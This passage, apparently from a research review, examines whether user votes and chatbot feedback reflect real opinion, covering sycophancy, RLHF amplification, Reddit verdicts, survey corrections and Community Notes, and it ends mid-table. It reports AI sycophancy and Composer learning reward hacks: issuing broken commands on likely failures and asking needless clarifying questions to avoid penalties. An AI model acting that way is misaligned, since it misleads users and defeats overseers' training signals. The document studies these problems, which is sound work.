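*Who's in Charge?* looked for Claude conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing a user's messages to a partner word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when the conversation had led users to act or judge against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users apparently rated conversations based on what they knew at the time, so someone who discovers a week later that the advice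 was bad has probably already given it a thumbs-up.

The same study tested a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. Users' preference for such answers therefore need not carry over fully to the finished model, though the preference model did little to counter it.

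Self-selection could explain some of the pattern in Claude's ratings, but probably not all of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of an assistant and asked all of them for ratings. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. It was 82% accurate under pressure, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. Unequal turnout can't explain that result, but the assistant's manner might, since it was also told to point out flaws in people's reasoning. Versions told to be more sycophantic than the ordinary one earned no better ratings. Users seem to rate a chatbot lower when it flatters them less than they are used to, but they don't necessarily want more flattery than usual.

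Neither study tested whether a deployed chatbot singles out gullible users, so that part of the 2024 result remains a finding about simulations.

### When does optimisation enlarge a small tilt?

If raters favour agreement only slightly, it might seem that a model trained on their choices would be only slightly sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why the effect can be much larger. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

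Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some possible answers agree with it and others correct it. A mixed pair contains one of each. The mixed-pair bias statistic for a prompt *x*, in the version for the Bradley-Terry formula, is

$$B(x) = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \log\frac{P(\text{raters prefer the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{raters prefer the correcting answer})}.$$

The average covers answers the model would give before this training. *B* is positive if raters lean towards agreement and negative if they lean towards correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, *B* is also the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones.

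*B* can have the opposite sign from what a simple count of wins would suggest, because the logarithm gives extra weight to pairs with lopsided votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the error is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet *B* is about −0.02.

Optimisation then makes high-reward answers more common. In the idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, the odds of agreement become

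$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta B}.$$

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, *B* is 0.2, and each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.22. If they instead prefer correction in 55%, each unit divides the odds by 1.22.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement rate if raters lean towards agreement | Agreement rate if raters lean towards correction |
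|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | Under 1% |

The tilt among raters is the same size in both columns, but its effect on the model grows with β. An equally small tilt towards correction would remove nearly all the sycophancy. A model that never agrees with the false belief to begin with would also not become sycophantic in this calculation, because its odds of agreeing would stay at zero.

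Unequal turnout can also produce the tilt. If users are evenly divided but those who prefer agreement react 1.22 times as often, the log-ratio used earlier for forum votes gives the same 0.2.

Real answers of the same kind vary in reward, so their average reward no longer determines whether that kind becomes more common under strong optimisation. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers have −1 and 10% have +2. The average for agreeing answers is −0.7, so weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. But at β = 1, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is about 1.07 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones, so a few very persuasive flattering answers are enough to make agreement more common.

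To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had publicly available ones score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied a simple form of optimisation, picking the highest-scoring of several answers from another model. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The researchers got the agreeing and correcting answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for answers that arise naturally.

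They also conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. In a chat product, the person who clicks thumbs up or down is always the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, these reactions are a riskier source of reward than independent raters' judgments.

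The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the tilt and keep agreement at 20%, however strong the optimisation. It would not lower agreement further, and the method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 seems to be a practical use of a similar idea.

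### The case for using reactions

Companies have good reasons to want this data despite its flaws. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. A user brings a real task and often knows whether the answer helped, for example whether a suggested repair stopped their washing machine from leaking, which an annotator can't easily judge.

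The reactions are also informative. Independent raters were more likely to judge a BlenderBot message good if users had liked it, and much less likely if users had disliked it, than they were for other messages. At Meta, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. The heart model's scores for ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the later changes in hearts from users. The model therefore predicted hearts well, but neither Meta result shows that the answers helped users.

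Thumbs-down ratings may be more trustworthy than thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which a developer can then investigate. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, now relies much more directly on users' responses to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' interactions with the model into rewards and releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to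 fool than a simulated test, so attempts at reward hacking are discovered sooner.

Composer still learned some reward hacks. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

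Developers can measure whether an edit stays in the code even for users who never click a feedback button, which avoids much of the problem of unequal turnout. Code is unusually well suited to this because the user's next actions often show whether it worked. Someone who follows bad advice about a marriage may never reveal the result in the chat.

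## Do votes agree with surveys?

A survey can reach people who never vote, so comparing its answers with votes can help show how far voters differ from everyone else. But the answers and votes may also differ because the survey reached different people, asked a different question, or showed people something different, such as a comment without its score. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to ask a random sample of readers about posts or comments whose votes they know. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies compare something close to votes with something close to a survey of readers.

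### How r/AmItheAsshole reaches a verdict

Moral verdicts allow the closest comparison between votes and surveys, because a survey can easily repeat the question that one subreddit asks. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with a label, such as YTA for "you're the asshole" or NTA for "not the asshole". Other labels mean that everyone is at fault, that no one is, or that the commenter needs more information. Users then vote on the comments. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the label of the highest-scoring comment as its verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*).

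Not everyone describes the rule this way. According to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), the bot adds up the upvotes of all the comments with each label. Suppose two NTA comments have 900 and 50 upvotes, and three YTA comments have 500, 400 and 300. The top comment makes the verdict NTA, but adding up the upvotes makes it YTA, by 1,200 to 950. The top-comment rule is probably the right one, since Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, and Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, describe it too. (The latter give the wait as 18 days, which looks like a slip.)

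Under that rule, a single comment determines the verdict, and people may have upvoted it because it was funny or well argued. It also tends to be posted early. *amitheasshole flairs*, which reports the bot's data for November 2022 to early April 2023, shows that the eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. The subreddit awards its author a point, so anyone who wants points has a reason to guess what the crowd will think and post it quickly. One user has collected at least 1,500 points.

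### Counting comments instead of votes

Researchers who build datasets from the subreddit often ignore the votes. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, along with 626,714 judgments. It counts the labels in direct replies to each post, so a comment with 2,000 upvotes counts the same as one with none. For example, a story about closing the door on a salesperson has seven judgments, all against the salesperson.

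This method removes the effects of voting, but commenters can still read each other's comments before writing their own. It also replaces voters with people willing to write out a judgment. Lourie and colleagues use each label's share of the judgments to estimate the chance that a community member holds that view, which is right only if commenters resemble other members. Even then, the estimate for any one story is often rough, because half of the stories have eight judgments or fewer.

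Lourie and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the stories' titles. In one pair, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. These answers can't be used to check the Reddit judgments, because the workers saw only a short phrase and the commenters had the whole story. The researchers also screened workers by how well they agreed with one another, which may have removed people with unusual views as well as careless ones.

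Verdicts favour the poster more often than comments do. The table below leaves out requests for more information and counts "no one is at fault" as favourable:

| Source | What it counts | Share favouring the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Botzer and colleagues | Comments, 2017 to August 2019 | 64% |
| Lourie and colleagues | Comments, November 2018 to April 2019 | 65% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Comments with a score of at least 3, to the end of 2020 | 66% |
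| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Verdicts on about 97,000 posts | 75% |
| *amitheasshole flairs* | Verdicts, November 2022 to April 2023 | 79% |

Verdicts may favour posters more often than comments do because voters are more lenient than commenters, but there are two simpler explanations. First, a verdict records only the winning side. If 64% of the comments on every post favoured the poster, and the top comment always agreed with the majority, 100% of verdicts would favour the poster. Second, condemned posters attract more comments. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, posts with a YTA verdict averaged 107.6 comments and those with an NTA verdict averaged 79.4, so counting comments across all posts gives the condemned ones extra weight. A fairer test would compare the top comment with the majority of comments on the same post.

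Botzer and colleagues found that votes on posts tend to agree with votes on comments. They trained a classifier to recognise whether a comment sides with the poster and applied it to the top comments in ten other subreddits. Posts whose top comment sided with the poster had higher scores. But much the same people presumably vote on a post and its comments, so we can infer little from this about readers who don't vote.

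### The same dilemmas in a survey

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, come closest to the missing comparison, although they were studying how people respond to others' opinions. They took 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, counted 54,827 verdicts in the comments, and put the same dilemmas to 2,159 adults. (The corpus they selected from contains more than 7 million verdicts, but the survey covers only those 135 posts.)

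The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. About 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom, and their average age was 39. They were probably more varied than Reddit's commenters, but they were not a random sample of the public or of the subreddit's readers.

The survey had three phases. Participants first learned the task and did a practice trial. They then judged two randomly chosen dilemmas, deciding for each whether the poster was at fault and saying how confident they were. Next, they saw how the Reddit commenters had split, how many on each side had sounded certain, or both, or they saw neither and sorted the dilemmas by topic instead. Chen and colleagues assigned people to these four groups at random. Participants then answered both questions again. In the last phase they filled in questionnaires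 about personality, decision-making and intellectual humility.

The initial answers are the most useful for checking Reddit's verdicts, because participants gave them before seeing Reddit commenters' verdicts. In the two groups that later saw how those verdicts split, 1,241 of 2,156 initial answers (58%) matched the majority of Reddit comments.

That figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose many posts that had divided Reddit. On average, the majority side had 66% of the comments on a post, so participants who judged like randomly chosen commenters would have matched the majority about 66% of the time. The eight-point shortfall is too large to be explained by chance in who took the survey.

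Some of the difference may arise because Prolific participants and Reddit commenters are different people. The commenters also chose which stories to judge, and could read earlier comments that may have drawn them towards the majority. Participants got their dilemmas at random and answered alone. They had only two options, and answered at least five years after the comments appeared. The study can't separate these explanations.

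The 58% average also doesn't show how often a survey would reach the same verdict as Reddit. The two majorities would always agree if 58% of participants sided with Reddit on every dilemma, but they would disagree half the time if 80% did so on half of the dilemmas and 36% on the other half. The survey collected about 32 initial verdicts per dilemma, enough to estimate opinion on each one to within about 17 percentage points. Chen and colleagues have published the data behind their statistics, so someone may be able to compare the majorities on each dilemma.

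Even that would compare the survey with comments rather than votes. Chen and colleagues avoided votes because Reddit provides only the totals at the time of collection, which other researchers can't reproduce. They also say herding tends to skew votes heavily towards the majority or official verdict.

### How information about others changes moral verdicts

The second set of answers shows how much people's moral judgments depend on knowing what others think:

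| Information shown | Changed their verdict | Changed it or became less confident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| How certain each side sounded | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| How opinion was split | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% |

People reconsidered moral judgments after seeing a few numbers, without reading any arguments. Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3% of those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. Seeing the numbers could also make people more confident. Among those whose confidence had room to rise, between 21% and 26% became more confident when given information, compared with 8.6% of those given none.

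How certain each side sounded also mattered. When participants saw only this information, 18.5% of those on the less certain side wavered, compared with 5.3% of the rest. When they also saw the split, certainty still made a difference for people in the majority, of whom 11.7% wavered if their side sounded less certain and 4.0% if it did not. For people in the minority, the figures were 20.3% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

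This adds to the evidence that herding involves changed opinions as well as extra clicks. Even the most effective display led only about 6 more people in every 100 to switch sides than would have switched anyway. The effect could be larger on Reddit, because readers see the score before they commit to an answer, or smaller, because nobody makes them study it. A survey that displayed scores would partly measure their effect.

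### What members and moderators say they value

Other surveys ask what people want from a community in general. *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users across 2,151 subreddits. Members of the same community disagreed about how safe it was. People in long-standing communities placed 30.1% more importance on trustworthiness than people in newer ones. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members did.

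That last finding is a reason not to treat moderators as representative of their members. Moderators are easier to survey, and they have thought about their community's norms, but they have to enforce the rules. When Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan asked 115 Reddit moderators in 2024 what they wanted to encourage, the most common answers were prosocial behaviour, engaging with other users, and keeping to the subreddit's topic and norms.

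*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, also from 2024, starts from votes instead. Goyal, Lambert and their co-authors used a language model to identify the values expressed in 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits. The model found most of the values that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and some new ones. Existing tools for measuring prosocial behaviour missed 82% of the values on average, so votes seem to reward much more than kindness.

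The overlap is weak evidence that votes and surveys agree. Members and voters could hold the same values but rank them in opposite orders. A value that is common in highly upvoted comments may be just as common in comments that nobody upvoted, in which case the votes did not select for it. The language model named the values, so someone who upvoted a comment because it was funny might not recognise the value attributed to it.

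Voters and moderators seem to differ over civility. Moderators often named prosocial behaviour as something to encourage, but in *The Language of Approval*, toxic language lowered a post's odds of a high score only slightly. The gap could arise because moderators are a small and unusual group, or because what people want others to do differs from what they enjoy reading. Nobody in these studies both voted on a comment and answered a survey about it, so the studies can't show which explanation matters more.

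### What people react to and what they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 users of Twitter, now called X, recruited in February 2023. Participants rated tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and tweets they would have seen in a feed sorted newest first. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely the user was to like them, reply to them or react in other ways, whereas the survey ratings did not rely on those reactions.

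Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological feed's. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets.

The gap seems to come mostly from the difference between reacting to a tweet and wanting more like it. A person may reply to a tweet because it infuriates them, and a system that counts replies will then show them more like it. Surveying the wrong people can't fully explain the gap, because each person rated tweets from their own feed.

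The result applies less directly to upvotes. A reply can express contempt, which an upvote rarely does, and Twitter, unlike Reddit, had no single score that combined approval and disapproval. The researchers also did not compare each user's likes with that user's ratings. A ranking based only on likes might have come closer to what people said they wanted.

Stated preferences also have problems. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted would reduce anger and hostility, but might also show people less from the other political side. Some users may have given answers they considered respectable. If somebody says they want less political argument and then spends an hour reading it, both the answer and the reading are evidence of their preferences, and it isn't obvious that the answer is always better evidence.

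### What people think others feel

In 2023, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues published *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*. They contacted people soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. On average, the readers overestimated it, especially those who spent more time on social media learning about politics.

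In follow-up experiments, people who saw feeds full of tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate thought the group as a whole was more outraged, and believed more strongly that its members accepted hostile communication. The gap between authors and readers arose because readers had only the text, while authors knew what they had felt. Votes played no part in that comparison, so the study doesn't show that upvotes overstate outrage.

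The finding matters for surveys because social norms depend partly on such beliefs about others. Suppose 30% of a forum's members approve of insulting opponents, but most members think that 70% do. A survey that asked "Do you approve of this?" would suggest that insults break the forum's norms, while one that asked "Is this acceptable here?" might suggest the opposite, since many people would answer by guessing what everyone else thinks. People could answer both questions honestly, and a vote might agree with either result.

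### Reward models and opinion polls

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang converted the scores into percentages, giving higher-scoring answers larger shares, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

For a question with *N* answers in a natural order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the measure of agreement is

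$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}.$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Alignment is 1 if the model and the group have the same distribution, and 0 if all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with AI systems and the feedback they gave, Yang used a similar measure and found that alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models tended to match the same groups best. In the Pew data, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Instructing the models to favour a particular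 group's views did not overcome the differences.

This result would be surprising if reward models simply copied Reddit's users, who are disproportionately college graduates. But Yang chose the models for their high RewardBench scores, not because they had learned from forum votes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of voters.

The measure may also favour some groups for reasons unrelated to opinion. Suppose a model gives each of four answers 25%. If a group's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, *W* is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.83. If another group's answers split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, *W* is 1.1 and the alignment is 0.63. The first group scores higher only because its answers are spread more evenly. Groups whose members disagree with one another could therefore appear near the top of every model's ranking.

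Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for social bias and examined five closely. Leading models preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion but matched stereotypes about gender and occupation. Averaging all four could give a score near zero and make a model look neutral. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) but not about gender (−0.37).

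These tests used labels from existing datasets rather than answers from a sample of people, so they can show that a model favors stereotypes, but not whether voters, annotators or the public do too.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the wording of the prompt could greatly change the result. One model chose the more pleasant of two situations 41.7% of the time when the prompt asked a general question, but 69.3% of the time when it asked for a pleasant situation. Yang's results may also depend on wording. Before concluding that a reward model disagrees with the public, a researcher should check that the disagreement persists across different wordings of the question.

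### What a direct test would need

A platform could test votes directly by inviting a random sample of a forum's readers, including those without accounts, to view a page of real comments in random order. The page would have working vote buttons but hide the scores. The comments should include some that scored badly and some that hardly anyone saw, since a sample of popular comments would leave out most of what readers may have rejected or missed.

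The survey would ask everyone about the same comments after they had read the page and had the chance to vote, since asking earlier could prompt them to vote. It would need to ask separately whether they personally approved of each comment, whether people should post such comments there, and how many other members they thought approved. The study should also record their actual clicks, since people who say they would have voted may be wrong.

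The results could divide the gap between votes and opinion into parts. Here is an invented example for one comment:

| Measure | Favourable share |
|---|---|
| Votes on the live site | 30% |
| Votes by sampled readers, with scores hidden and order random | 40% |
| Approval among the sampled readers who voted | 45% |
| Approval among all sampled readers | 60% |

The live votes understate approval by 30 percentage points. Half of that gap, the fall from 60% to 45%, comes from who votes. Another 5 points come from voters who approved of the comment but downvoted it, perhaps for being off-topic. The remaining 10 points come from conditions on the live site, such as visible scores, the comment's position, and votes from outsiders or bots. A second group of readers who saw the scores would help separate herding from the other conditions.

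The test would also measure how often approvers vote compared with disapprovers. Suppose 3,000 readers each see 20 comments, for a total of 60,000 views, and approve in 60% of cases. If approvers vote 2% of the time and disapprovers 5%, the study would record 720 votes from approvers and 1,200 from disapprovers. The estimated ratio of their voting rates would be 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.44. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because some readers would vote several times. If the study used 100 comments, each would get only about 19 votes, so the estimate would be much more precise for the whole forum than for any single comment.

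People who ignore the survey invitation are the hardest problem, because they may be the same people who ignore vote buttons. Paying respondents and keeping the survey short would help. The platform could also check whether account holders who accepted had voted more in the past than those who declined. If 30% of those who accepted and 10% of those who declined had voted in the previous month, the survey would still be missing many of the readers it was meant to reach.

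## Can votes be corrected to represent the people who did not vote?

Weighting votes by position and hiding scores don't recover the opinions of people who saw a comment and didn't vote. To estimate those opinions, a researcher has to assume something about the non-voters or collect new data from them. A survey of readers would measure how far votes differ from opinion, but it needs the platform's cooperation, and most people who use votes as evidence have only the votes.

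### Reweighting groups of readers

In post-stratification, a researcher divides readers into groups, calculates the approval rate among each group's voters, and averages those rates, weighting each by the group's share of all readers. This method assumes that non-voters resemble the voters in their group.

Suppose 10,000 people read a comment, of whom 2,000 are regulars and 8,000 are occasional readers:

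| Group | Readers | Share who approve | Share who vote | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 60 | 140 |
| Occasional readers | 8,000 | 67.5% | 1.5% | 81 | 39 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 60% | 3.2% | 141 | 179 |

Approval among voters is 141 out of 320, or 44%, so the comment looks unpopular. But regulars cast 62.5% of the votes and make up only 20% of the readers. Weighting each group by its share of readers gives

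$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 67.5\% = 60\%,$$

which is the true figure. Each regular's vote now stands for 10 readers and each occasional reader's for about 67. Since the estimate depends so heavily on 120 votes from occasional readers, its margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 5 for the raw votes.

The correction works here because approvers and disapprovers within each group vote at the same rate. Suppose instead that 2% of disapprovers among the occasional readers vote, but only 1% of approvers. Occasional readers then cast 54 upvotes and 52 downvotes, while the regulars vote as before. Raw approval is 37%, and reweighting raises it only to 47%, still 13 points too low. Reweighting corrects for the excess of regulars, but not for the difference between the occasional readers who voted (51% approval) and those who didn't (68%).

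A researcher who has only the votes and the group sizes can't tell which of these situations applies. Using smaller groups may help. For example, a platform could divide the occasional readers by the other communities they visit. If people who visit the same communities tend to agree about the comment, unequal turnout within each group distorts the estimate less.

### How an Xbox poll got an election right

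Post-stratification has corrected samples far less representative than this one. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll that ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

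Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These traits combine into 176,256 possible groups, about one for every two respondents. Many groups must have been empty, so the researchers couldn't simply average the answers in each one.

They used multilevel regression, a model in which each trait raises or lowers the chance of supporting Obama. The model pulls the estimated effect of a trait towards the average when few respondents have that trait. An estimate for older women in Ohio can therefore draw on older men in Ohio and older women elsewhere, even if hardly any older women in Ohio answered. The researchers then weighted each group by its share of the 2008 electorate, based on exit polls of 101,638 people. With $N_j$ people in group *j* and an estimated level of support $\hat{y}_j$, the overall estimate is

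$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The day before the election, the estimate differed from the actual result by 0.6 percentage points. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, whom an Xbox poll might seem unlikely to represent, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

Wang and colleagues knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which predict the next vote very well, and they had an estimate of how many voters had each combination of traits. Forums release neither kind of data. A company such as Reddit could group users by account age, activity and the communities they visit, but those traits may be weak predictors of whether someone approves of a particular comment.

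Opinion affected participation in the election polls too. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that campaign events changed who answered from day to day more than they changed how people intended to vote. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for party and found that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. This resembles the example in which occasional readers who disapproved were more likely to vote. The researchers could correct for the difference in response rates because they had asked about party.

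Comment votes are harder to correct than election polls, because nobody can ask readers in advance how they will react to a particular comment. Pollsters can also check a poll against the election result, but there is no count of all a forum's readers' opinions to check a correction against.

### What the votes alone can rule out

Without assuming anything about non-voters, a researcher can calculate the lowest and highest approval rates that the votes allow. The comment with a score of −80 had 10,000 readers, of whom 120 voted it up and 200 voted it down. Approval among readers could be as low as 1.2%, if only the 120 upvoters approve, or as high as 98%, if all 9,680 non-voters approve too.

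Such worst-case bounds are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. If *f* is the share of readers who vote and *p* is the share of votes that are up, then

$$fp \;\le\; \text{true approval} \;\le\; fp + (1-f).$$

The range is 1 − *f* wide, or 96.8 percentage points here, and it shrinks only if a larger share of readers votes. If 37.5% of votes are upvotes, more than 80% of readers would have to vote before the votes could prove that most readers disapprove.

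An assumption about turnout narrows the range. If people who disapprove are at least as likely to vote as people who approve, true approval is between 37.5% and 98%. If the ratio of the two voting rates is between 0.4 and 2.5, true approval is between 19% and 60%, as calculated earlier. Any conclusion more precise than "between 1% and 98%" depends partly on an assumption of this kind. The usual reading of a score assumes that the two sides vote at the same rate.

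### Calibrating votes with a small survey

A random survey can measure the error in the votes, so a researcher doesn't have to assume how large that error is. The survey can be fairly small if the votes are already informative. In prediction-powered inference, the votes are used to predict approval for every comment, and the survey measures how far off those predictions are on average.

Suppose a forum publishes 50,000 comments in a month, and a researcher wants to know their average approval rate among readers. The average share of upvotes is 45%. The researcher picks 200 comments at random and asks 50 randomly chosen readers about each one. For those 200 comments, the average approval rate in the survey is 58% and the average share of upvotes is 44%. The estimate is

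$$\text{survey average} + \lambda\left(\text{vote average, all comments} - \text{vote average, surveyed comments}\right).$$

With λ set to 1, this gives 58 + (45 − 44) = 59%. The votes are 14 points too low on average, but that error appears in both vote averages and cancels out. The votes only show that the 200 surveyed comments were slightly less popular than usual.

The votes make the estimate more precise if they tend to be higher for comments that readers like more. Suppose the surveyed approval rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The survey alone would then have a standard error of 20/√200, or 1.4 points. If the gap between surveyed approval and the share of upvotes has a standard deviation of only 10 points, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.7. A survey without the votes would need 800 comments to match that. (Errors are somewhat larger if the same readers judge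 many comments.)

If votes hardly track approval, they add noise to the estimate. The researcher can then set λ below 1, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the survey. The data can guide this choice, since λ should be small when the votes predict the survey answers poorly.

The method has several conditions:

- The researcher must choose both the comments and the readers at random from the population that the claim is about.
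- The survey question must match the claim. A question about whether people liked a comment can't calibrate a claim about whether such comments are acceptable.
- The votes and survey answers should come from the same period, because a correction measured in March may be wrong by December.
- If a reward model's predictions take the place of votes, the model must not have trained on the survey answers used to correct it.

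Comments without votes still need a prediction. The researcher can assign them 50%, or any other value, so long as the same rule applies to surveyed and unsurveyed comments.

Refusals can undo much of the benefit. If only 30% of the selected readers answer, the worst-case bounds on the survey result are 70 points wide. That is narrower than 97 points, but ruling out the extremes still requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

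The correction also applies to an average. Votes that are 14 points too low on average may be 40 points too low for one comment and 10 too high for another. A calibrated estimate could show how much readers approve of a forum's comments overall, or of its sarcastic comments if the survey includes enough of them, but not whether they approve of a particular comment.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across viewpoints

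Bridging-based ranking also changes how much different people's approval counts, but it aims to find content that appeals to people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings suggest agreement across viewpoints.

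Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the project still had that name. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, on a scale from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater term $i_u$ is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note term $i_n$ is the part of a note's appeal that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note. In the 2022 version, the threshold was 0.40.

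The algorithm learns all of these numbers by finding values that predict the ratings well, without any information about who is on the left or right. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that the resulting viewpoints nevertheless match party politics closely. The viewpoint number had one sign for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, and the opposite sign for 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members.

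To see why the note term rewards approval from both sides, suppose raters belong to two camps with viewpoints +1 and −1. The overall mean is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient, so their rater terms are zero. Of the 100 people who rate each note, 80 belong to the +1 camp:

| | Helpful, +1 camp | Helpful, −1 camp | Helpful, all raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
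| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

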